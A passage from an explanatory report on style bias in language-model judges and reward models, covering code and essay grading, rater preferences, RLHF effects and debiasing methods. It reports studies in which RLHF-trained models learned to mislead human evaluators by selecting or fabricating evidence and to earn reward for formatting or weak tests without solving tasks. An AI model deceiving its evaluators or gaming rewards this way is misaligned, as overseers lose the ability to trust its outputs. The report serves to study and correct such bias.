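| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |

Ties count as failures, so a score near 50% doesn't mean a judge was guessing. The style index by itself is also a poor guide to how well a model judges. Qwen3.5-4B reacted to style more than the larger model from the same family but was much better at recognising the stronger idea. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had an index of 0.08 when it was given a fixed set of related papers, but it never scored the stronger idea higher. It seems to have given nearly everything the same score.

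The index overstates the problem in one respect, because it includes changes in clarity scores, and a judge has good reason to change those when the writing changes. Style moved the clarity scores most, by 1.19 points on average. The shift of 0.70 points in feasibility is harder to justify. Some of that shift may reflect changes in content, since human checkers found that 7% of a sample of rewrites had not preserved the substance. Random variation between scorings would also raise the index.

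Changing the style replaced 4.6% of the ideas in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top 30. If a group could fund only 30 experiments, the change in style would alter about five of them.

Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style had mixed results. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's success against polished weak ideas from 63% to 85%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 75% to 53%. Ji and colleagues also trained a small model to describe each text's style to the judge. Across the general-purpose judges and all settings, the descriptions raised success against polished weak ideas from 55% to 90%, while the style index fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. The improvement came mainly from better recognition of substance.

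### Judges of computer code

Code makes a good test because people can run a program to check whether it works. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages. They then made changes that did not affect what the programs did, and asked eight models whether each program was correct. These are GPT-4o's results for Python.

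| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment stating "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comment stating that an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Comment stating that a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| Unused function added | 77.7% | 67.2% |
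| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |

Adding two words of self-praise to incorrect programs raised the share that GPT-4o accepted from 37% to 49%. Unreadable variable names also made it more lenient, so it wasn't simply rewarding tidy code. Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect, but they are false statements, so this result is closer to deception than to presentation.

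Faros AI's *The effort halo* provides some contrary evidence. The company, which sells software for evaluating AI coding tools, tested its own judge, which scores a proposed code change (a patch) from 0 to 1 against a checklist of requirements. Among patches that had failed every test, those from one AI model averaged 0.86, although that model had solved only 16% of the tasks. Those from a model that had solved 33% had a lower average.

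Models that scored higher than their results justified also tended to write more comments, logging and error handling, but Faros AI found that adding these features to failed patches without repairing the faults did not raise the scores. Neutral comments changed the average score by −0.009 and comments praising the patch changed it by +0.003, neither distinguishable from zero. Adding logging, error handling and comments together to 149 Python patches lowered the average by 0.05, partly because the additions went beyond the task.

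Faros AI concludes that its judge rewards a patch's overall structure. The company's best evidence is that patches from the same underlying model scored about 0.21 higher with one set of coding tools than with another. But better tools may also produce patches closer to working, even among those that fail every test. Faros AI reached its explanation by elimination and did not test it by rewriting a patch's structure while keeping its behaviour the same.

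Persuasive comments swayed GPT-4o in the study by Moon and colleagues but not the judge at Faros AI. A detailed checklist may have protected that judge by making it check particular requirements instead of giving a general verdict. This is a guess, because the two tests also used different programs and judges. Faros AI has a commercial interest in showing that its judge is hard to fool, though it also published a fault in its own product. It now treats differences of less than 0.07 points between models as ties.

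Judges' preferences can also differ from programmers'. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges and found that the best of them matched developers' preferences only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. In conversations about code, the judges preferred longer explanations, while the developers preferred shorter ones.

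### Judges of people's essays

An essay grader has to decide whether language quality should affect the grade. It should in an English test, but it may count for little in a history essay. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) told two models to grade content and ignore grammar, style and non-standard English. They wrote answers to 20 essay questions, then made versions with grammatical errors, informal wording or non-native phrasing.

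| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B: points lost out of 10 | Qwen 2.5 72B: points lost out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal wording | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant, so the instruction did not work well enough. The informal versions come closest to a test of vocabulary, but they changed more than word choice. Rewriting an argument in slang can make it less precise, so independent readers should confirm that the reasoning is intact before anyone treats the whole 1.90 points as bias.

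The same changes had little effect on mathematics and programming answers. The mathematics result is not very reassuring, because both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and their scores barely correlated with the human grades.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used real essays, including 12,100 from the TOEFL, a test of English for people with other first languages. Within each proficiency band assigned by the test's own graders, a model trained to grade the essays consistently gave higher scores to speakers of European languages and lower scores to speakers of East Asian languages. The mix of essays used in training did not explain the pattern. Language should affect the scores, since the TOEFL measures English, but writers in the same band should not get systematically different scores because of their first language, unless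 the human bands were themselves biased.

The evidence on length is more favorable to the models. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with length on one set of student essays, *ASAP 2.0*, and that the model relied on length less than the human graders did. On another set, the model relied on length somewhat more than they did, with a correlation of 0.33. The larger problem was that the models tended to give lower scores than people did. A school can correct a uniform offset by adding the same number of points to every score, but that won't remove the disadvantage of a student who loses marks for non-native phrasing.

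### Whether reasoning before scoring helps

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with this feature on and off. To test for length bias, they had another model make the worse answer in each pair wordier. The largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters, kept the same verdict in 83.5% of cases with reasoning on and 73.9% with it off. On the harder chat questions, reasoning raised the rate from 59.5% to 71.9%, but the verdict still changed in more than a quarter of cases.

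Reasoning also improved that model's accuracy on the harder chat questions from 60% to 79%. The smallest model's accuracy on those questions barely changed and stayed below 50%. Reasoning can probably keep a model from being distracted only if the model is already able to recognise the better answer.

Soumik's results for Claude and Gemini also support the use of reasoning, but the code study shows that it is not a reliable safeguard. Moon and colleagues had their judges reason step by step throughout, and the surface changes still affected their judgements. Having the judges write test cases first did not remove the problem either.

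The strongest recent models may do better, but these studies don't establish this. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off for seven of their judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the judges on equal terms. An organisation that uses such a model with reasoning on should therefore test it that way.

### What to demand before trusting a judge

A vendor will often offer a figure for agreement with human raters. This is weak evidence against a bias towards polish, because the raters may share it. The figure can also mislead in other ways. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human raters on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.51. Kappa corrects for chance agreement:

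κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance can't explain all of the gap they attribute to it. If chance agreement were one third, as they assume, an observed agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The 84.9% figure excludes comparisons that the human raters called ties, which probably explains much of the difference. A buyer should ask how the vendor counted ties.

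Cases with a known answer are more informative than human preferences for testing judges. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with human preferences to a similar degree, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.47. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, their kappas were 0.88 and 0.28. Someone choosing between them on human preferences alone would have missed this large difference in their ability to recognise a correct answer.

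The known-answer cases should include some in which the wrong answer looks better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs a plain, correct solution to an arithmetic problem with a professionally formatted wrong one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a general method of removing an attractive feature from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. People should check such pairs by reading them. In one example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, the supposedly hedged answer contains no hedge, so the pair tests only the effect of confident wording in the wrong answer.

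A judge may fail on such a pair because it can't solve the problem, so the buyer should ask for results on the same cases with both answers in plain form. If a judge chooses correctly in 90% of the plain pairs and 70% of the pairs with a polished wrong answer, polish accounts for the 20-point drop. If it scores 70% on both, the judge is too weak for the task, but polish isn't causing its errors.

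Paired tests on the buyer's own material should come next, because a judge's preferences can change with the subject, as they did for markdown. The vendor should report whether scores rose or fell, since an average size of change, like the style index, doesn't show whether polished applicants gain or lose.

The judge should also give separate scores for substance and form, and the organisation should base its decision on the substance score unless form is part of the target. Adding criteria to the prompt is not enough. Soumik's rubric included separate scores for accuracy, clarity and three other qualities, but the judge did not have to base its choice of winner on them, and agreement with human raters barely changed.

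A substance score still needs a paired test when it is separate from the style score, because style also affected the feasibility scores of research ideas. If the rent fund asks a judge to score urgency and writing quality separately, rewriting Lee's statement in Dana's style should raise the writing score without changing the urgency score.

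## Testing reward models and what training on them does

A language-model judge's preference for polish may come from the reward model its developers used in training. The case against this kind of training has four steps:

1. Raters' choices lean towards good presentation.
2. Reward models trained on those choices lean towards it further.
3. Training raises whatever the reward model scores highly.
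4. The trained model's answers therefore gain polish faster than substance.

Raters favour some kinds of presentation, and reward models accept padding and jargon more readily than people do. The effect of training on these reward models is less certain, because it depends on how much a model's answers vary in polish and in quality, and because the best-known experiment measured how convincing answers were rather than how polished they were.

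### What raters reward

Compar:IA is a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 of these votes, covering 116 models. They added differences in formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, so their estimate for each kind of formatting adjusts for the other kinds and for which models wrote the answers.

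An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. For headings the odds were 9% higher, and for lists 7%. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text, and the figure for bold fell to 11% after also adjusting for length and vocabulary.

Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning the vote among users who voted after a single question, compared with 7% among those who had asked more. People may rely less on formatting once they know more about a model, or the users who choose to continue may have different tasks or tastes.

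These are associations, and a more capable model may also organise its answers better. If bold text merely misled voters, removing its influence should bring the arena's ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, fell from 0.72 to 0.70 when they adjusted for formatting. Its correlations with six narrower tests also fell, but none of the falls was statistically significant, and each test covered only 10 to 38 of the models. The same adjustment moved Mistral Medium from second place to 15th, and we can't tell from the votes alone which place it deserved.

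Length is similarly ambiguous. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to AI answers in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, a one standard deviation increase in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, while more lists and headings went with a rating 1.9 points higher. People also tended to call the answer they chose more factual when it was longer than the other answers.

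Half of those answers had 57 words or fewer, so longer ones probably often contained more information. The French votes fit this explanation, since extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among answers below the median length but only 6% higher odds among those above it.

Raters' tastes also differ. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A reward model that learns one score for everyone averages over these differences.

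### Where reward models go further than people

In principle, a paired test can separate the effect of length from the effect of information. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran one on people and on four reward models trained on the same collection of preference pairs. It covered five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. Vagueness is not really a presentation feature, because an answer loses substance when it replaces one specific claim with several general ones.

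| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People strongly preferred lists but usually rejected padding and jargon. The reward models' scores favoured lists just as strongly, but they also favoured the padded or jargon-filled version roughly twice as often as people did. The evidence here that raters favour presentation is therefore limited to structure, and the evidence that reward models favour it more than raters do is limited to length and jargon.

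Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Both figures come from the altered pairs, not the models' training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. The difference in sign matters more, because it means that, on average, people slightly disfavoured answers with more of a feature while the model favoured them.

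The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, the models matched the raters no better than chance. If one party picks the jargon version 47.5% of the time and the other independently picks it 20.9% of the time, they will disagree on about 49% of pairs.

The result for structure needs checking. The annotators in *Judging the Judges* preferred formatting only slightly. The appendix by Bharadwaj and colleagues also prints an instruction to remove flattery where the instruction for making the unstructured versions should be. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs did not properly test structure.

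Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs to look for the source of the models' preferences. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was labelled the preferred one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

These counts make it plausible that the models learned from an imbalance in the labels, but they do not show that the models simply exaggerated it. The reward models chose jargon in 47.5% of the altered pairs, less often than the labels did. A better explanation may be that technical terms accompany better answers in ordinary data, so a model learns to score answers with those terms higher. People reject the same terms when nothing else in the answer has improved.

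*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text among the style features that can raise a reward model's score.

### Retraining on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples that break the link between a feature, such as jargon, and winning. They took preference pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing response. They kept the original winner, so the models were trained on pairs in which the response with the feature lost.

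They made between 500 and 1,000 new examples for each feature and further trained the reward models on them, sometimes mixed with ordinary examples. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
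|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy (flattery) | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The models clearly improved only on jargon and vagueness. They had already matched people's preference for structure, so training them to penalize it may have made them worse. A developer should therefore compare a model's judgments with people's, or with known correct answers, before training it to penalize a feature.

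Retraining the models on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked fairly well. They then chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and the version with jargon about 23% of the time, close to the rate for humans. Their scores on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

GPT-4o wrote both the new training examples and the test pairs from the same instructions. The retrained models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's version of jargon in particular, so the improvement could be smaller on other texts.

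### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Even a reward model with a known bias may do little harm, depending on how a developer uses it. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Let

reward = Q + bP

where Q is quality, P is polish and b is the weight on polish. Q and P are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

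The reward then has a variance of 1 + b². The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer has an average reward of 1.77 × sqrt(1 + b²). Quality contributes a fraction 1/(1 + b²) of that, and polish contributes the rest. Compared with an answer picked at random, the gains are

gain in quality = 1.77 / sqrt(1 + b²)

gain in polish = 1.77b / sqrt(1 + b²)

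| Weight on polish (b) | Gain in quality | Gain in polish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

A weight of 0.5 reduces the possible gain in quality by only 11%. A weight of 1 reduces it by 29%, and the developer would need about 100 answers instead of 16 to make up the loss.

Polish increases b times as much as quality, so it increases faster only if b is above 1. A biased reward alone therefore doesn't establish the conclusion of the four-step argument.

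But answers to the same question may differ much more in polish than in quality. If someone asks a capable model for the capital of France 16 times, every answer will probably be right, so the reward model can only favor one over another for its presentation. If quality varies a quarter as much as polish, a weight of 0.5 on polish has the same effect as a weight of 2 in the table, when each gain is measured in its own standard deviations. Training on easy questions should therefore mostly change how the answers look.

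Polish can also rise when the reward is unbiased. If quality and polish have a correlation of 0.5 and b is zero, choosing the highest-quality answer raises polish by 0.88 standard deviations. So more polished answers after training are not proof that the reward model favours polish.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same issue for flattery. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model on a reward model's scores. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), that analysis shows that whether this training increases or decreases a behaviour depends on a covariance between the behaviour and the learned reward across the model's answers before training. In the example, the covariance between polish and reward is b plus the correlation between polish and quality.

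Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of choosing among its answers, but in theory it raises quality and polish in the same ratio. The usual method maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. With the same Q and P, the ideal solution raises average quality by 1/β and average polish by b/β. Real training may favour polish more than this, because learning to add headings is probably easier than learning facts the model lacks.

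Training also carries more risk than selection. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used six reward models to improve a very small language model's answers to personal questions. A larger model then graded how well the answers met each user's wishes. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average grade from 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.23, depending on the reward model.

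Reinforcement learning gave averages from 0.08 to 0.33, and with two of the six reward models the answers were worse than before training. The researchers set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, which makes such failures more likely. They don't trace the failures to presentation, so the result supports only the general point that training on an imperfect reward can reduce the quality the developer wants.

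The reward model that was least accurate on ready-made pairs produced the second-best trained model, so accuracy on pairs is not a sufficient test. Running the best-of-16 example on real questions would give a developer better evidence. Independent graders would compare the answers the reward model chose with answers picked at random, scoring quality and polish separately. This directly estimates the gains in quality and polish, and it costs much less than training a model.

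### Training on human approval

The best-known experiment on what this training does to answers is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The reward for the story answers came from models that imitated human judgments. The researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the task, because people who checked programs in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests each.

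Wen and colleagues then paid 35 readers and 10 students to judge answers given before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed.

People also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. With a reward model built for the story task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

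The experiment supports the claim that training on approval can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. Much of the change was not better presentation, though. The story model learned to choose evidence selectively or make it up, which is closer to deception than to polish. The programs won more approval even though they became harder to read.

Later work has weakened the evidence from the stories. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. In terms of the best-of-16 example, the reward no longer depended on Q.

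Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story settings with a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the stories, accuracy was close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the text.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also work with limited information. But the 2024 paper does not mention these restrictions. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problems. The programming result is therefore in less doubt than the story results, though it may also be inflated.

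The dispute matters for scoring applications because a model that rates a tenant's urgency without court records is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. It can assess whether the tenant's account is convincing but can't check whether it is true.

The evidence on length is more direct. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) reports that reward correlated strongly with length and that reinforcement learning consistently made answers longer. Wen and colleagues cite it as a case where the longer answers were also of lower quality. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) says that models trained on human feedback use more headings, lists and bold text than the models they started from, but it gives this as background and does not measure it. Together, these sources make it likely that training on human preferences adds polish, but they are weaker evidence that it adds polish faster than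 substance, especially for current models.

### Scoring what people write

Reward models learn mainly from comparisons between AI answers, but an organisation may use one, or a judge trained with one, to score people's work. A reward model that relies on errors and length may have little basis for ranking two competent texts that are similar in length and number of errors.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. Twenty AI models wrote the texts, and eleven trained annotators scored them for qualities such as originality and style. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and pairs whose texts differed greatly in length. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

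Standard reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, barely above chance. Ying and colleagues contrast this with scores of up to 95% on RewardBench. The two tests also differ in ways other than errors and length, so the gap does not measure how much reward models depend on those two clues. On English texts in the category that includes cover letters and résumés, the four standard models scored between 48% and 65%.

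Reward models that reason before choosing did better, but the paper's headline figure of 81.8% comes from one model's results in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%. General-purpose judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reasoned first did no better than the rest. The best model's scores show that the annotators' choices followed a pattern a machine could learn, so disagreement among people can't fully explain the poor results.

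Two of the four standard reward models have the same English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake, but leaving one of them out would raise the average only to 53.5%. The texts were also only loosely matched for length, since the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

These results show that standard reward models are poor at telling good writing from merely competent writing, but not that they favour polish. When such a model ranks two competent cover letters, presentation may decide the order because the model can detect little else.

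Every text in the benchmark was AI-written, so the benchmark doesn't show how reward models treat human writing. Other evidence suggests they may score it differently from AI writing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that sensitivity to an AI model's style explains about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models. Xu and colleagues found a preference for AI-written résumé summaries, and the reward for the film review rose after GPT-4o fixed its typos.

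These findings suggest that a reward model trained on AI text would often give lower scores to plain or misspelled human writing, though none of the studies tests this directly. Misspellings are rare in AI answers, so the training pairs may contain little information about how much a misspelling should lower the score, and two reward models could treat misspellings very differently.

The harm would depend on who else applies. Suppose a model takes 0.5 points off every statement that a person wrote unaided. If everyone writes their own, the ranking doesn't change. If half of the applicants use a chatbot, the other half have to be 0.5 points better to get the same score.

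An organisation should therefore run its paired test on a mixed pool, in which an AI has polished only some of the weaker human-written statements. Counting how many of the polished statements rank above stronger, unpolished ones would show how much people who write without AI stand to lose.

### Replies to the argument

When the target is a reader's satisfaction, a reward model should favour structure that helps the reader, such as numbered steps for resetting a router. People often want structure, and in the paired test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models' preferences about it differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs. This does not justify favouring structure when assessing a tenant's need, which has nothing to do with whether the form contains a list.

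Ma and colleagues offer evidence that reward models rely little on style. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one to meet the user's particular wishes and the other to miss them. When another AI model reworded every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Simple classifiers given only features of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, identified the better answer at most 65% of the time.

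The tests suggest that style does not give away the right answers in this benchmark, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, and it shows little about how reward models respond when style differs sharply. The rewording test changed both answers, so it did not measure what happens when only one is polished. The classifiers' score of 65% falls within the reward models' range of 60% to 68% in that test, although the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own pairs. The reward models' accuracy before rewording also differs from the paper's main results by up to 6.5 points, about three times the largest change that rewording produced.

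A third reply is that developers increasingly train models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a calculation is right. That avoids raters' tastes, but form can still earn points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a model that collected points for correct formatting while failing the problem. The mistake was to add the two rewards together. If a correct answer earns 1 point and good formatting earns 0.2, a tidy wrong answer still earns 0.2. The remedy was to multiply, for example

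reward = correctness × (1 + 0.2 × format)

where each term is 1 or 0. A wrong answer then earns nothing, however tidy it is.

Even so, early training may mostly improve presentation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mainly strengthened a model's internal features for paragraph breaks, markdown and breaks between reasoning steps. Accuracy rose sharply under strict marking but only modestly under lenient marking. The models seem to have learned largely to format answers they could already find so that the checking program could read them.

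A computed reward is also only as good as the check that produces it. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a program calculated the reward from two easy tests, which code could pass without working. For the rent fund, software could compare a hearing date with court records, but it could not calculate how badly a family needs the money.

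## Reducing the weight on presentation and checking the result

The rent fund can change its application form, the text the model reads, the way the fund makes decisions, or the model itself. Changing the form works with any model, including a vendor's product that the fund can't inspect. Changing the model requires access to its internals and often to its training data.

### Changing the form

The easiest remedy is to ask for each important fact in its own field, such as the hearing date, the rent owed and any serious illness. The model then scores the fields and never sees the statement, so Lee's 40-word statement and Dana's 220-word one would lead to the same result. Most of the work is deciding which facts matter. This approach fails when someone's trouble doesn't fit the fields, as with a tenant whose landlord has cut off the heating. The fund can add a box for other circumstances, but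 a person should read it, because a model would be scoring prose again. Extra fields also make the form longer, which may put off some of the people most in need.

The fund could also offer every applicant writing help. The spelling tool that Wiles and colleagues tested is a good example to follow, because it corrected the writing and left applicants to supply the facts. A chatbot that drafts the whole statement might invent facts. Either tool would cost little per person, but if mainly confident writers used it, the gap in polish would widen. The fund should therefore build the help into the form instead of linking to it.

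Someone should ask applicants about any blanks before their forms are scored. If 60 of the fund's 200 monthly applications had a blank that mattered, and each call took ten minutes, the calls would take ten hours a month. Some people won't answer. If the fund scores their blanks as signs of low need, it penalises them for missing a call. It should instead look for the missing information in records it already holds and, if it isn't there, have a caseworker decide the case.

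### Changing what the model reads

If the fund keeps the free-text statement, software can extract the facts from it and pass only those to the model, but it may miss more facts in clumsy writing. Suppose a statement contains six important facts, and the software finds each one 98% of the time in polished statements and 90% of the time in clumsy ones. If its mistakes are independent, it will find all six in 89% of the polished statements (0.98⁶) but only 53% of the clumsy ones (0.90⁶). A paired test has to start from the original statements, because one that starts from the extracted facts would miss this problem. Letting applicants correct the extracted list would catch many of the errors, though it would add a step.

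The other option is to have an AI rewrite every statement in one plain style. This keeps details that no list of fields would include. The AI has to rewrite both Dana's and Lee's statements, because rewriting leaves its own marks, such as corrected typos. Rewriting takes little work, and most of the effort goes into checking that no facts were lost or changed. "My husband gets angry when I talk about leaving" could become "there is tension at home", which loses a warning of violence. Caseworkers should always be able to read the original.

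### Changing how the fund decides

Presentation affects decisions less when the evidence is better, as when résumé screeners could see the whole CV. The fund could get hearing dates from the court and arrears figures from the landlord, though this takes time and raises privacy questions. The approach fails if the fund asks applicants to collect the documents themselves, since people who struggle with forms will probably struggle with that too.

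Having a person review cases near the cutoff helps only if the range of scores reviewed is wide enough. The cutoff is 0.70 and Lee scored 0.64, so a review of scores between 0.65 and 0.75 would miss Lee, even though polishing Lee's statement raised the score to 0.80. The fund should use its paired test to set the range. If rewriting moved 95% of scores by no more than 0.16, the range would be 0.54 to 0.86, which could include half of all applicants. Reviewers respond to polish too, so they should work from the facts or a phone call, without seeing the model's score.

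### What RM-Bench measures

Researchers who correct reward models often measure the result with RM-Bench, a set of 1,327 prompts about general chat, code, mathematics and safety. As *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains, RM-Bench separates style from correctness by giving each prompt a right answer and a wrong one, each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

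- In the three easy comparisons, the right answer has the richer style.
- In the three normal ones, both answers have the same style.
- In the three hard ones, the wrong answer has the richer style.

A model that always chose the richer style would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. But a model with scores of 90%, 70% and 50% has the same average as one with 70% on all three, even though only the first relies on style.

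### Editing a model's activity as it scores

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a method called CIRM, which leaves the trained model as it is and changes some of its internal activity each time it scores an answer. It works like this:

1. Run 500 preference examples through the reward model and record how active each neuron is.
2. Measure five features of each answer: its length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt.
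3. For each feature, find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with it.
4. When scoring a new answer, set those neurons to their median activity from step 1.

These neurons then contribute the same amount whether an answer is long or short. CIRM needs no retraining, and the researchers edited less than 2% of each model's neurons. But the developer has to know which features to look for.

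The changes on RM-Bench were small and inconsistent. Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for a reward model called GRM but fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for another, FsfairX. One possible reason is that the tuning process selected 1.7% of GRM's neurons for editing but less than 0.1% of FsfairX's.

A much simpler correction, subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every character, did better on RM-Bench for both models. It raised FsfairX's hard accuracy to 59.6% and its average from 71.3% to 73.0%. When the reward model was used to choose training data, CIRM did better on the raw win rate. With GRM choosing the data, a Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 47.5% to 50.1% with CIRM and fell to 40.2% with the length penalty. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and it may favour long answers. After the win rate was adjusted for length, the penalty did better, with 44.5% against CIRM's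 41.9%.

### Removing a direction from the model

The correction in *One Bias After Another* also leaves the trained model alone. It acts on the final list of numbers, h, from which the model computes its reward. For length, the researchers took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had an AI pad them to an average of 477. They averaged h over the padded solutions and over the short ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to a length of one, the difference is a direction, p, that represents padding. The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

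corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Suppose h had only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8). Then p · h is 2, and the corrected h is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with p is zero, so the reward can no longer depend on this direction.

The researchers then tested how often five reward models scored a right answer above a wrong one of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Right answer short | Right answer padded | Right answer padded, after correction |
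|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The correction brought each model's results on padded answers closer to its results on short ones, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, had looked accurate on padded answers only because it scored longer answers higher. After the correction it did no better than chance, because the correction can't add an ability the model lacked.

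The method worked even better on hedging. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the right answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. After the correction, the loss was less than 2 points for every model. Applicants who hedge in interviews may be marked down in the same way. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction.

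The method fails when the model stores the unwanted feature together with information it needs. The researchers could not reduce reward models' agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones. The same could happen with polish if a model represented fluent writing and clear facts in the same direction.

### Reweighting the training examples

*Patterning in Practice* corrects the data instead. Patterning gives each training example its own weight and then trains the model again. Wang and colleagues started with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 preference pairs, and proceeded as follows:

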